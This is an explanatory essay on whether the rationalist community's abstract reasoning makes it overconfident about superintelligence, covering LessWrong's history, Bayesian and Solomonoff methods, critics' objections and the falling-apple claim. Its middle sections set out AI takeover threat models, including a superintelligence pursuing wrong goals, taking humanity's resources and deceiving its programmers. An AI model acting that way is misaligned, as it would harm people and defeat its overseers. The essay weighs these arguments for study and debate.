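# Does the rationalist community's way of reasoning make it overconfident about superintelligence?

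## Who are the rationalists, and how do they reason about superintelligence?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and institutions that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and the internet forum LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, which to them means holding accurate beliefs and choosing actions that achieve their aims. Many also fear that AI will endanger humanity. Their main worry is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

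Critics argue that people who reason mostly in the abstract, without experiments or engineering, overestimate what a superintelligence could do and are more confident in their conclusions than is justified. Judging this criticism requires knowing where the rationalist community came from, what tools it uses to reason, and exactly what its members conclude.

### Origins

The interest in AI came before the forum. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to instill them, and the institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment.

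The teaching of rationality started as a means to this end. Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, in *History of Less Wrong*, recount that Yudkowsky ran a mailing list in the early 2000s and despaired of the reasoning he met there. He tried to teach people Bayes's theorem, failed, and went off to do AI safety research himself. When that went too slowly, he set out to train the people who could help. So the founder held strong views about AI before the community had a method, and it would be a mistake to picture a neutral school of reasoning that later happened upon superintelligence. (This says nothing about whether the views are correct.)

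In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the blog's theme was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as wishful thinking and overconfidence. Yudkowsky's daily posts there and on LessWrong, which he started in 2009, became known as the Sequences. They cover topics from probability theory to morality and AI, and they remain the community's common reading. LessWrong declined badly in 2015 and 2016, and a new team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017.

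The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the effective altruism movement both have close ties to the rationalists. Bostrom, whom the *Timeline of the rationality community* lists among the early contributors to Overcoming Bias, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to academics and technology executives. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Deku-shrub and colleagues count effective altruism among the ideas that grew out of LessWrong, but this gives LessWrong too much credit, since philosophers at Oxford, among them William MacAskill and Toby Ord, built much of the movement, and global poverty was an early concern. The two movements share many people and habits of thought, but plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no particular view about superintelligence.

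### The tools

Rationalists' central tool is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose a workshop buys bolts from two suppliers. One box in ten comes from the bad supplier, whose bolts crack in 60% of stress tests, and the rest come from the good supplier, whose bolts crack in 5%. Before any test, the odds that an unlabelled box is bad are 1 to 9. If the first bolt cracks, the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%, because a crack is twelve times as likely from a bad box as from a good one (60 divided by 5). If a second bolt cracks, the odds rise to 144 to 9, or about 94%. In general, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

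The workshop can take all three numbers from its records. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so anyone who applies the rule there must estimate the numbers by judgement, and any error in those estimates will carry through to the result.

Yudkowsky thinks Bayes's theorem applies even when people reason without numbers. When the science journalist John Horgan asked him what was so great about it, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he called it "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". Just as a car cannot run without fuel, he argued, nobody can arrive at an accurate belief without reasonable starting assumptions and strong enough evidence. He added that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, often know the theorem but rarely make up specific probabilities to use in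 it. He thinks the benefit comes from knowing at a gut level that some calculation exists and that one's evidence either suffices or doesn't.

Rationalists state many probabilities, including for events that can happen only once, such as "a 10% chance of nuclear war this century." They take the figure to describe the speaker's uncertainty, and others can infer from it roughly what bets the speaker would accept. On one traditional view, a probability describes how often something happens over many trials, so the nuclear war figure is meaningless because nobody can rerun the century.

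Rationalists also often use thought experiments. The best known involves an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky argued to Horgan that such a machine would be answering a different question from the one humans ask when they wonder what they should do, and would not be making a reasoning error that more intelligence might correct. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. The thought experiment does not show how likely a real AI is to end up with such a goal.

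The community also often uses a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on planning. Taking the inside view means judging a claim by the details of the argument for it, while taking the outside view means judging it by how similar claims have usually turned out. A couple renovating a kitchen take the inside view when they add up the separate jobs and expect to finish in two months. If their neighbours' kitchens all took five months, the couple would expect five on the outside view. In his sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (2016), Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who runs the website Idle Words, imagines strangers in robes who come to the door and argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will land in two years. Someone taking the inside view would be convinced by the argument, while someone taking the outside view would notice that the strangers wear robes and speak in unison.

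The outside view judges how likely something is by how similar cases turned out, so the result depends on which cases count as similar. Warnings about superintelligence look likely to be wrong if we compare them with past prophecies of doom, but more plausible if we compare the arrival of superintelligence with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one.

### Solomonoff induction

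Behind the everyday tools stands an ideal. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on all the data. It works as follows:

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the string.
3. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of its length. A program ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.
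4. Strike out every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
5. Let the survivors vote on the next digit, each according to its weight.

After the digits 01010101, many programs still fit the data. One repeats 01 forever, and another prints those eight digits and then switches to all 1s. The second needs a longer description, so the method gives it less weight and predicts that the next digit is probably 0.

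The method would learn fast in a world with a short description, because it would make very few mistakes. Suppose a program K bits long generates the data. It starts with a weight of 1 in 2^K (2 multiplied by itself K times) and keeps that weight, because no observation contradicts it. The weights of all the programs initially add up to at most 1. Each time the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong side and is removed. After K mistakes, only the true program's weight can be left, so the vote can be wrong at most K times.

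No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually print something and which will run forever. It is a standard for reasoners, as a frictionless engine is a standard for engines. It encourages the idea that scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data. Yudkowsky took this idea as far as claiming that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity after seeing a few video frames of a falling apple.

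### The usual chain of reasoning

The argument about superintelligence has a fairly standard form. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the argument in this form, and the Idle Words talk gives a fair account of it before attacking it.

The argument begins with the premise that minds are physical. Brains think, and they are ordinary matter in a very complicated arrangement, so some arrangement of matter can think. Religious believers in a soul may reject this, and so may the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that quantum effects play a special role in the brain. Cegłowski accepts it, as do most people who work on AI.

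Next, human intelligence is not the upper limit. Evolution built the brain under constraints unrelated to thinking well. MIRI's example is the human birth canal, which could widen only so far before it interfered with walking upright. The program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and could beat any human after three days, without studying any human games. Cegłowski compares human intelligence to the speed of a cheetah, which might have seemed the fastest possible on land until somebody built a motorcycle. But he also notes that the real limit is an empirical question, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

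Machines also have hardware advantages. By MIRI's figures, transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and an AI can sometimes gain computing power by using more chips. Software can also be copied, so a second copy of a trained AI needs only a computer to run on, while a human expert takes decades to raise and train.

AI can then improve AI. The statistician I. J. Good called the resulting feedback loop, in which capability rises very fast, an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky used a single number, k, to explain to Horgan when this would happen. Suppose a first improvement of size d makes the AI smart enough to find another of size k × d, then one of k² × d, and so on. If k is a constant below 1, the total gain levels off at d / (1 − k), which is twice the first improvement when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. He calls this a fizzle. If k stays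 above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the last and the process continues towards some very high limit.

Nobody has measured k for an AI of the relevant kind, so Yudkowsky argues from indirect evidence. He says that progress in computer chess did not stall at the human level, and that our ancestors did not need exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees to become much cleverer. Both facts are evidence against a ceiling near human intelligence. They are less direct evidence about k, because neither case involved a mind redesigning itself. Human programmers improved the chess machines, and natural selection improved the brains.

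The last step in the argument goes from great intelligence to great power. MIRI asks the reader to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at ten thousand times human speed and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to beat humanity in a conflict for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one. It concedes that the need for physical tests would slow the scientists down, but replies that clever thinkers find ways to test less.

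### Four different conclusions

People on both sides tend to accept or reject this as a whole, but it contains at least four claims, and a person can accept the earlier ones without the later ones.

The claim that superintelligence is possible more or less follows from the first two links in the chain, and it is the easiest claim to defend. Whether superintelligence will come soon depends on things the chain leaves out, such as money, chips and the state of research. Yudkowsky told Horgan that no graph could be used to predict the date, and that people who don't know the date should allow for a wide range rather than assume it is far off. MIRI has since become more definite, and would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

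A third claim is that a superintelligence could do nearly anything physics allows. This is much stronger than the claim that it would outthink us. A machine might be better than every human scientist and still spend years on a problem because the experiments take years, or fail because it can't get the facts it needs. Most of the dispute about abstract reasoning concerns this third claim.

The final claim is that a superintelligence would probably kill us. MIRI's argument for this needs further premises about motive: that a superintelligence would pursue goals tenaciously, that current training methods would give it the wrong goals, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to take resources humans need. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Horgan that whether our methods for controlling weaker AI will work on stronger AI is "logically distinct" from whether an intelligence explosion happens.

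Rationalists disagree widely about these claims. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not act soon, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, gave much lower estimates in 2023, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover in which most humans die at 11%. Hanson, who was involved in Overcoming Bias from the start, disputes an earlier step in the argument. In a long debate with Yudkowsky on that blog in 2008, he argued that machine intelligence would grow from many innovations spread across the economy, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest.

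MIRI's estimates are at the high end of this range, and others in the field know it. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of 44 people, one commenter said they had correctly predicted that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than everyone else. A criticism of MIRI's 90% may not apply to Christiano's 11%.

### What overconfidence would mean

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Someone who makes a hundred predictions at 90% is well calibrated at that level if about ninety come true, and overconfident if only seventy do. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the evidence, or one's record, supports. Those probabilities can be too low as well as too high, so a sceptic who gives superintelligence a 0.1% chance of ever arriving is also making a very confident claim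 and needs strong evidence for it.

A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since things with a 10% chance do happen. After an extinction, no one would be left to check the forecasts. Evidence about whether rationalists are overconfident about superintelligence therefore has to come from their record on questions that have resolved and from the quality of the reasoning behind their estimates.

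Showing that a style of reasoning makes people overconfident takes more than the poor record or bad argument that would be enough to show that one author is overconfident. Many people who use the style would have to err in the same direction, and do so more than people who tackle the same questions by other means. It would also help to identify a feature of the method that raises confidence and that its users fail to correct for. The spread between 11% and 90% suggests that the shared tools do not determine the answer, and that much of the difference must come from the judgements each person feeds in. That makes it harder for critics to blame the style for MIRI's figure, and for MIRI to cite the style in support of it.

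Even if the rationalists' style of reasoning were proven faulty, that would not change the facts about AI. When Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that belief in the Singularity, the transformation that superintelligence might bring, was an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapists whatever the facts about AI are. If the community were found to be overconfident, that would be a reason to trust its stated probabilities less and move them towards what other evidence supports. The resulting probability might still be alarming.

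## What do the critics say is wrong with this reasoning?

Horgan's remark about escapism is one of many complaints about how rationalists reach their conclusions, and the critics doubt different things. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, expects machines to become smarter than people, but in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he denies that much would happen the next day. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), doubts that anyone knows how to build such a machine. Cegłowski doubts most of the steps in the chain. Mark, a LessWrong member who explained his exit in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), thought advanced technology could end human suffering and that rationalists were criticizing it for reasons they had never tested.

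### Mistaking one's own gifts for what matters

Kelly discusses a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and orders the parts for a nanotechnology factory by email. He thinks the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. He calls the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His main objection is that science needs experiments, which take calendar time.

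In a companion piece, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly says "smart guys who like to think" make this mistake because they put their own success down to intelligence, so they expect more intelligence to bring more success in everything. He thinks much of success comes from data, experience and persistence, and that the most innovative science often comes from people who are not the smartest.

The writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) makes the same diagnosis in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* and extends it to strength, cunning and beauty, each of which can tempt people who have it to see the whole world in terms of it. He adds that when a civilisation rewards one kind of mind, the people who do well by having it imagine a god with more of what they have, and then fear it. In the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski compares them to nine-year-olds in a tent, frightened by their own shadows on the canvas.

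Both men give examples of intelligence failing to bring success or control. Rao mentions the unimpressive life stories of people with record IQs. Cegłowski had a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft, and he doubts that Stephen Hawking could have talked a cat into a cat carrier. I don't think these examples are strong evidence. The gap between a record IQ and an average one is small compared with the gap rationalists have in mind, which is more like the one between humans and chimpanzees. And even if Hawking couldn't have done this, humans as a species decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed.

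Cegłowski argues that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation. His example weakens the claim that human dominance proves what a single brilliant mind can do. It is less forceful against an AI that starts out connected to that civilisation.

One well-documented case of the error Kelly describes comes from Yudkowsky himself. *The final book of rationality* (2018), a blog summary of his collected essays, recounts that around 1996 he thought intelligence mattered more than anything else. His parents told him he needed life experience, but he disagreed, and concluded that a superintelligence would also be supremely moral. He later gave up the belief that intelligence brings goodness, and much of his work since has argued the opposite. But he still believes that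 intelligence brings enormous power, which is the belief Kelly disputes.

One commenter under *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* suspected that AI-risk advocates get their picture of extreme intelligence from idealised models such as Solomonoff induction, and so come to treat a superintelligence as nearly omniscient. The same commenter wondered whether the community had projected its own reliance on abstract thought onto the future machine. Someone defending MIRI replied that nobody there had come to worry about AI deceiving its programmers or designing pathogens because of an equation, and that the mathematics just gave people something firmer to discuss than rival intuitions. That seems right about deception and pathogens. It is less convincing about Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity and the falling apple, which does look like it treats Solomonoff induction as a description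 of a real machine.

### Arguments that nobody can test

Cegłowski told his audience that "AI risk is string theory for computer programmers." He meant that it is fun, interesting and out of reach of experiment, so people can build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles without ever having to test them. He distrusts anyone who feels confident in a preposterous conclusion reached through a long chain of abstract reasoning, since any of the many steps could be wrong.

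Maciej Cegłowski doesn't object to calculation itself. His Idle Words talk opens with the Los Alamos physicists who worked out, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks the study of the mind today is more like alchemy in the seventeenth century. The alchemists asked good questions and kept careful notebooks, but their instruments were too crude for the discoveries they needed, and they couldn't tell which of their clues were false leads.

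The string theory comparison was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because researchers then had no AI system on which to test most claims about deception or unwanted goals. They now run such tests routinely, so the criticism no longer applies to the field as a whole, though it still applies to claims about systems far more capable than any that exist.

Mark, who had been leading a LessWrong discussion group on the Sequences, came to think they taught by example the bad habit of using thought experiments as evidence. When a thought experiment makes something feel wrong, he wrote, the right response is to ask "how can I test my beliefs here?" He thought people working directly on scientific and engineering problems, such as Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing, were much less likely to make serious mistakes than the community's theorists.

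The response was surprisingly friendly, and several people thanked him. One wrote that "people in this community update too much on clever arguments", admitted to doing it too, and held up the physicist Richard Feynman as a model. Feynman once gave his students a beautiful argument for the conservation of gravitational energy, then told them that it might be false, since nature does not have to match our reasoning, and that somebody had to check.

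One objection to Mark was that thought experiments are evidence, because they can draw attention to a hypothesis that people had ignored, and taking a hypothesis more seriously already means raising its probability. On this view, a well-calibrated person would still change their estimate much less after a thought experiment than after a real test.

Mark had called Einstein's thought experiments useful for teaching but not an example of how to arrive at truth. A commenter asked how Einstein did arrive at it, since he could hardly have got there by luck. The commenter suggested that Mark's point might still hold if Einstein's ability is so rare, or his method works so seldom (say once in a thousand tries), that everyone else should heavily discount the feeling that an untested idea must be right. They could stop once they had a record of predicting which untested ideas would succeed. This seems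 to me the most useful suggestion in the discussion, because checking a record could settle a question that people might otherwise argue about forever by debating whether thought experiments are respectable.

### From "if" to "when"

Newport wrote his essay after Yudkowsky discussed his 2025 book with the journalist Ezra Klein. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky went straight to why superintelligence would be dangerous and never explained how anyone would build it. He compares this to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker thought anyone would be able to clone a dinosaur.

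Newport thinks rationalists used to ask what would happen *if* a dangerous AI existed. They had a sound reason to ask even if they thought it unlikely, because expected harm is probability multiplied by damage. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad as a thousand certain deaths. After ChatGPT came out and everything suddenly seemed possible, they began to ask what would happen *when* superintelligence arrived. He thinks they had no new argument that it would arrive, but had spent so many years on the consequences that they took the general excitement as proof they had been right. In his view, some now hold the belief with "evangelical conviction". He would rather rely on people with engineering experience, who can study the latest systems and make reasonable predictions.

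Newport's account is partly plausible. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people judge it more likely, and few people have imagined superintelligence as thoroughly as the rationalists have. His account may describe many who joined the community later, but it fits its founder, Yudkowsky, poorly. Yudkowsky set up an institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI, so he was already asking when it would arrive, rather than whether, two decades before ChatGPT.

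In the comments, a safety researcher called Steven agreed with Newport that language models would not lead to superintelligence and that it was not imminent, but thought it wildly overconfident to be 95% sure that it was more than 20 years away. Steven considered roughly even odds reasonable, and 20% or 80% defensible. On the dinosaur analogy, Steven argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, with optimists expecting success in five years and sceptics in fifteen, the conference should certainly discuss fences.

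Steven also disputed one of the signs of zealotry that Newport cited. Yudkowsky had told Klein that he wanted the "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn, and Newport took this as contempt for anyone who wasn't an original believer. Steven understood it as a remark about newcomers who don't realise that language models aren't the only kind of AI.

Newport's technical evidence soon went out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. His example shows that studying the latest systems doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though the progress since he wrote doesn't prove that superintelligence is close.

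### What a diagnosis can prove

Much of this criticism explains why rationalists hold their beliefs, but as Yudkowsky objected to Horgan, that does not settle the facts about AI. Philosophers call the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the ring even though daydreaming is a terrible way to learn chemistry.

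The origin of a belief still matters, though, when we use the belief as evidence. Suppose you take a child's temperature and the thermometer reads 39 degrees, but then you find out that it reads 39 whatever you put it in. You have lost one reason to think the child is ill, though the child may still be, and you have to rely on whatever else you know, such as a hot forehead. In the same way, if rationalists overrate intelligence because they are clever, their confidence is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it seemed.

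The critics also need evidence that the rationalists' way of reasoning is unreliable, independent of their disagreement with its conclusions. One commenter told Mark that he seemed to have sorted prominent futurists into those he thought were basically correct and those he thought were mistaken, and then noticed that the mistaken ones liked thought experiments and were close to LessWrong. If so, his evidence that this way of reasoning produces errors was that the people who use it disagreed with him.

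Arguments about motive can also be applied to the critics who make them. If people who think for a living overestimate what thinking can do, then people who have spent their careers struggling to make machinery work may overestimate how hard the world is to change. Neither argument shows who is right about AI.

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski's UFO visitors, with their robes and unanswerable arguments, illustrate a different criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that worry about superintelligence resembles a religion, with an all-powerful being, an approaching end of the world, a small group of people who can prevent it, and a need for donations. He also counts four routes to immortality in it, including one in which we already live in a simulation and someone has kept backups. Most movements like this have been wrong, so someone who has met several can reasonably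 be suspicious of the next before hearing its case.

To explain why a good argument shouldn't settle the matter, he borrows an idea from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's most popular writers. As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by cranks. Each convinced him, then the rebuttal convinced him, and so on. But the histories contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be true. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on such subjects, and he called his resulting refusal to be persuaded "epistemic learned helplessness".

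Under the rule for updating odds, how far an argument should move you depends on how often you fall for bad ones. If you start with odds of 1 to 99 on a strange theory, and a skilled advocate can convince you 90% of the time when such a theory is true and 80% of the time when it is false, then being convinced multiplies the odds by 90/80. That raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%. If false theories convinced you only 10% of the time, being convinced would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to about 8%. Cegłowski considers himself easy to persuade. He used to listen to late-night radio about conspiracies while driving home from the airport, and would pull over in fear of a UFO.

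People on LessWrong usually concede that these ideas resemble some disreputable ones, and that someone with little time may reasonably start out doubtful. But they reply that the ideas also attract many careful people who are trying to find their own mistakes, which is less typical of cults. They also argue that resemblance is weak evidence once you can examine the arguments themselves, and that a person who refuses to look at them can never learn that this time the strange claim is true.

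I think that answer is about half right. If a man selling you a used car seems shifty, his manner is a good reason to be careful. It hardly matters once a mechanic has taken the whole car apart and found nothing wrong, but if the mechanic couldn't open the gearbox, it is still a reason to worry about the gearbox. Readers can examine some steps in the argument about superintelligence for themselves, such as the claim that minds are physical. Other steps depend on estimates that nobody can look up, such as how much each improvement to an AI would help it find the next. On those steps readers are relying on somebody's judgement, so it is fair to ask how good such people's judgement usually is.

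### Are clever people less biased?

Two lines of psychological research bear on this, and popular accounts have exaggerated both.

The first concerns the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave people short descriptions of well-known biases and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. Participants rated themselves as less biased than the average person, and those who did better on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. In *The New Yorker*, Jonah Lehrer reported this as showing that smart people are more prone to bias. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out that West's team had said nearly the reverse, that people with more cognitive ability are less prone to most biases, though not to the blind spot.

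Later results made even that finding less clear. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no link between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a small link in the opposite direction for mathematics scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans, using reasoning puzzles instead of asking participants for old test scores. In both experiments the correlation between ability and blind spot was 0.20, which means the two share 4% of their variation (0.20 squared).

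Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants rate the average person just after the experimenter tells them that people in general show a bias, so they may rate that person as biased because they believe what they were told. Their second experiment also measured how prone participants actually were to six biases. More able participants were less prone to three of them, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). Ability made no detectable difference to the other three, which included the self-serving bias.

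The second line of research tests whether clever people use their cleverness to defend their side. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment, designed to mislead anyone who looked only at the largest number. For example, the table might show that 200 people who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while among those who didn't use it 100 got better and 20 got worse. The largest number is the 200 users who improved, but they are only 67% of users, while 83% of non-users improved. Some participants saw figures like these for a skin cream and others for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun ban, liberals and conservatives disagreed about what the same data showed, and the gap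 was widest among the most numerate.

This famous result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. They then ran their own test, with a plan published in advance, on 2,355 Americans and five political issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side. But being good with numbers helped almost exactly as much when the answer didn't suit them as when it did. On gun control, the original topic, it helped more, if anything, when the answer didn't suit them. A 2024 study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, again found people favouring their own side, but its evidence on whether numeracy changes that was inconclusive.

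None of these experiments tested rationalists, and all of them used short tasks with quick answers, which is not much like estimating the future of AI. They provide no good evidence that cleverness makes people worse at reasoning about what they care about. But taking sides distorted clever people's judgement about as much as anyone else's, so rationalists have little reason to feel safe. Years of studying biases might reduce this distortion or might only make people more confident, and nobody seems to have measured which.

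### How the community forms and checks its beliefs

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community from outside, looking at its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes career advice from the same circle and goes to work at an AI company, where the research that seems most relevant also comes from those forums. Funding helped the circle grow, notably from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Ahmed's team argue that moral conviction and factual claims have fused in this culture, and that anyone weighing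 the claims needs to understand how.

Some insiders say much the same. *aog's Shortform*, on an effective altruism forum, calls views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread more through friendships and popular writing than through independent thought. It adds that this is true of most subjects, and that new worldviews often need a group of people to develop them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. If a hundred people hold a view because they all read the same three authors, their agreement is about as strong as evidence as agreement among three people.

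But every field recruits students and gives them a reading list. Cancer researchers also hire people who think cancer is important. Ahmed's team describe how beliefs spread in AI safety, which doesn't show how often those beliefs are true. A healthy field would differ from a sect in how it treats people who disagree.

The rationalist community looks more open to criticism than Cegłowski's robed visitors. LessWrong published Mark's farewell, and one member was partly disappointed that he hadn't written more. The discussion under the post is still public, and includes Mark's remark to another commenter that the Sequences had resulted in "the production of idiots". LessWrong also published *Why I Am Not a Rationalist*, whose author reports that friends had warned of a cult, and argues that "huge errors are possible when reasoning beyond limited data". In the interviews for FAR AI's *Big Picture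 AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked experts in the field to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, which suggests that people there know deference is a problem. Some funders have also paid for dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety work, gave one of the top prizes in an essay contest to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

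However, a community can thank its critics and give them prizes without changing its beliefs. Mark had concluded as much by the time he left. He wrote that he was burned out on trying to reform LessWrong from the inside, and that he suspected the social pressures of a forum worked against the kind of rationality he wanted it to teach.

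## How much could a superintelligence work out from very little data?

How much any mind could learn from a given set of observations is partly a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The community's boldest statement on it is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the source of the claim about the falling apple and general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

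### The story and the claim

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as they are here. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, timed so that people on Earth see one change each second. Reading bright as 1 and dim as 0, they collect about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, in the month and a half before the changes stop.

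Researchers notice that the sequence roughly repeats at regular intervals and begin to treat it as a picture. After years of work they are left with two theories, one of which is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. After the third picture, physicists have to make a major revision to their theory of how the objects move. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

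Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used only a tiny part of the information his senses gave him. A superintelligence connected to a webcam, he says, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, and perhaps by the first if it could also see a bent blade of grass. The theory would only be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", possibly ranked below Newton's. His reasons are that the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense, and that mathematicians had invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it.

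He also writes that he would like to say no mind will ever come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently, but that he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on a superintelligence. He would bet money that none will, though not at very extreme odds. So he is confident that the data contain a great deal of information, but much less confident that any machine would extract most of it.

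### Counting the bits

Yudkowsky himself says that, under the mathematics behind the story, one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If a detective has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) equally likely suspects, a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly removes half of them whatever the answer, so twenty such questions leave one suspect. A lopsided question removes fewer on average. If 90% of the suspects are right-handed, asking whether the culprit is right-handed removes 10% of them nine times out of ten and 90% of them one time out of ten, which averages 18%.

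Under Solomonoff induction, a law of nature that takes 8,000 bits (about a kilobyte) to write down needs roughly 8,000 bits of evidence to make up for its low starting weight. One LessWrong commenter guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte. A single colour frame from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. By this count, one frame has about 900 times as many bits as the theory needs. This is why people who know the mathematics don't find the claim absurd.

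But the bits have to be relevant to the law. A frame that is equally probable under Newton's theory and Einstein's leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many pixels it has. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his list of limits includes the rule that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Most of the 7.4 million bits describe the colour of the apple, the position of the lamp and the pattern on the wallpaper. Any program that reproduces the frame must specify all of this, and how a camera turns light into numbers. Another commenter suspected that these details would take far more bits to specify than the laws of physics. An ideal reasoner might then prefer a slightly more complicated law if it allowed a simpler account of the camera.

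Further frames add less information than their size suggests. The apple's position in two frames gives its speed, and a third frame gives its acceleration. If the acceleration stays constant, the reasoner can predict the fourth frame. A binary digit that the reasoner can predict with 99% confidence provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so about a dozen of them provide as much information as one toss of a fair coin.

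### What a webcam leaves out

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal answered Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal distinguishes two things Yudkowsky might have meant. A machine might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, as a monkey at a typewriter might happen to type Newton's law, or it might have grounds for thinking the equations are true. Only the second would help the machine achieve anything, and titotal argues that a few frames cannot provide those grounds.

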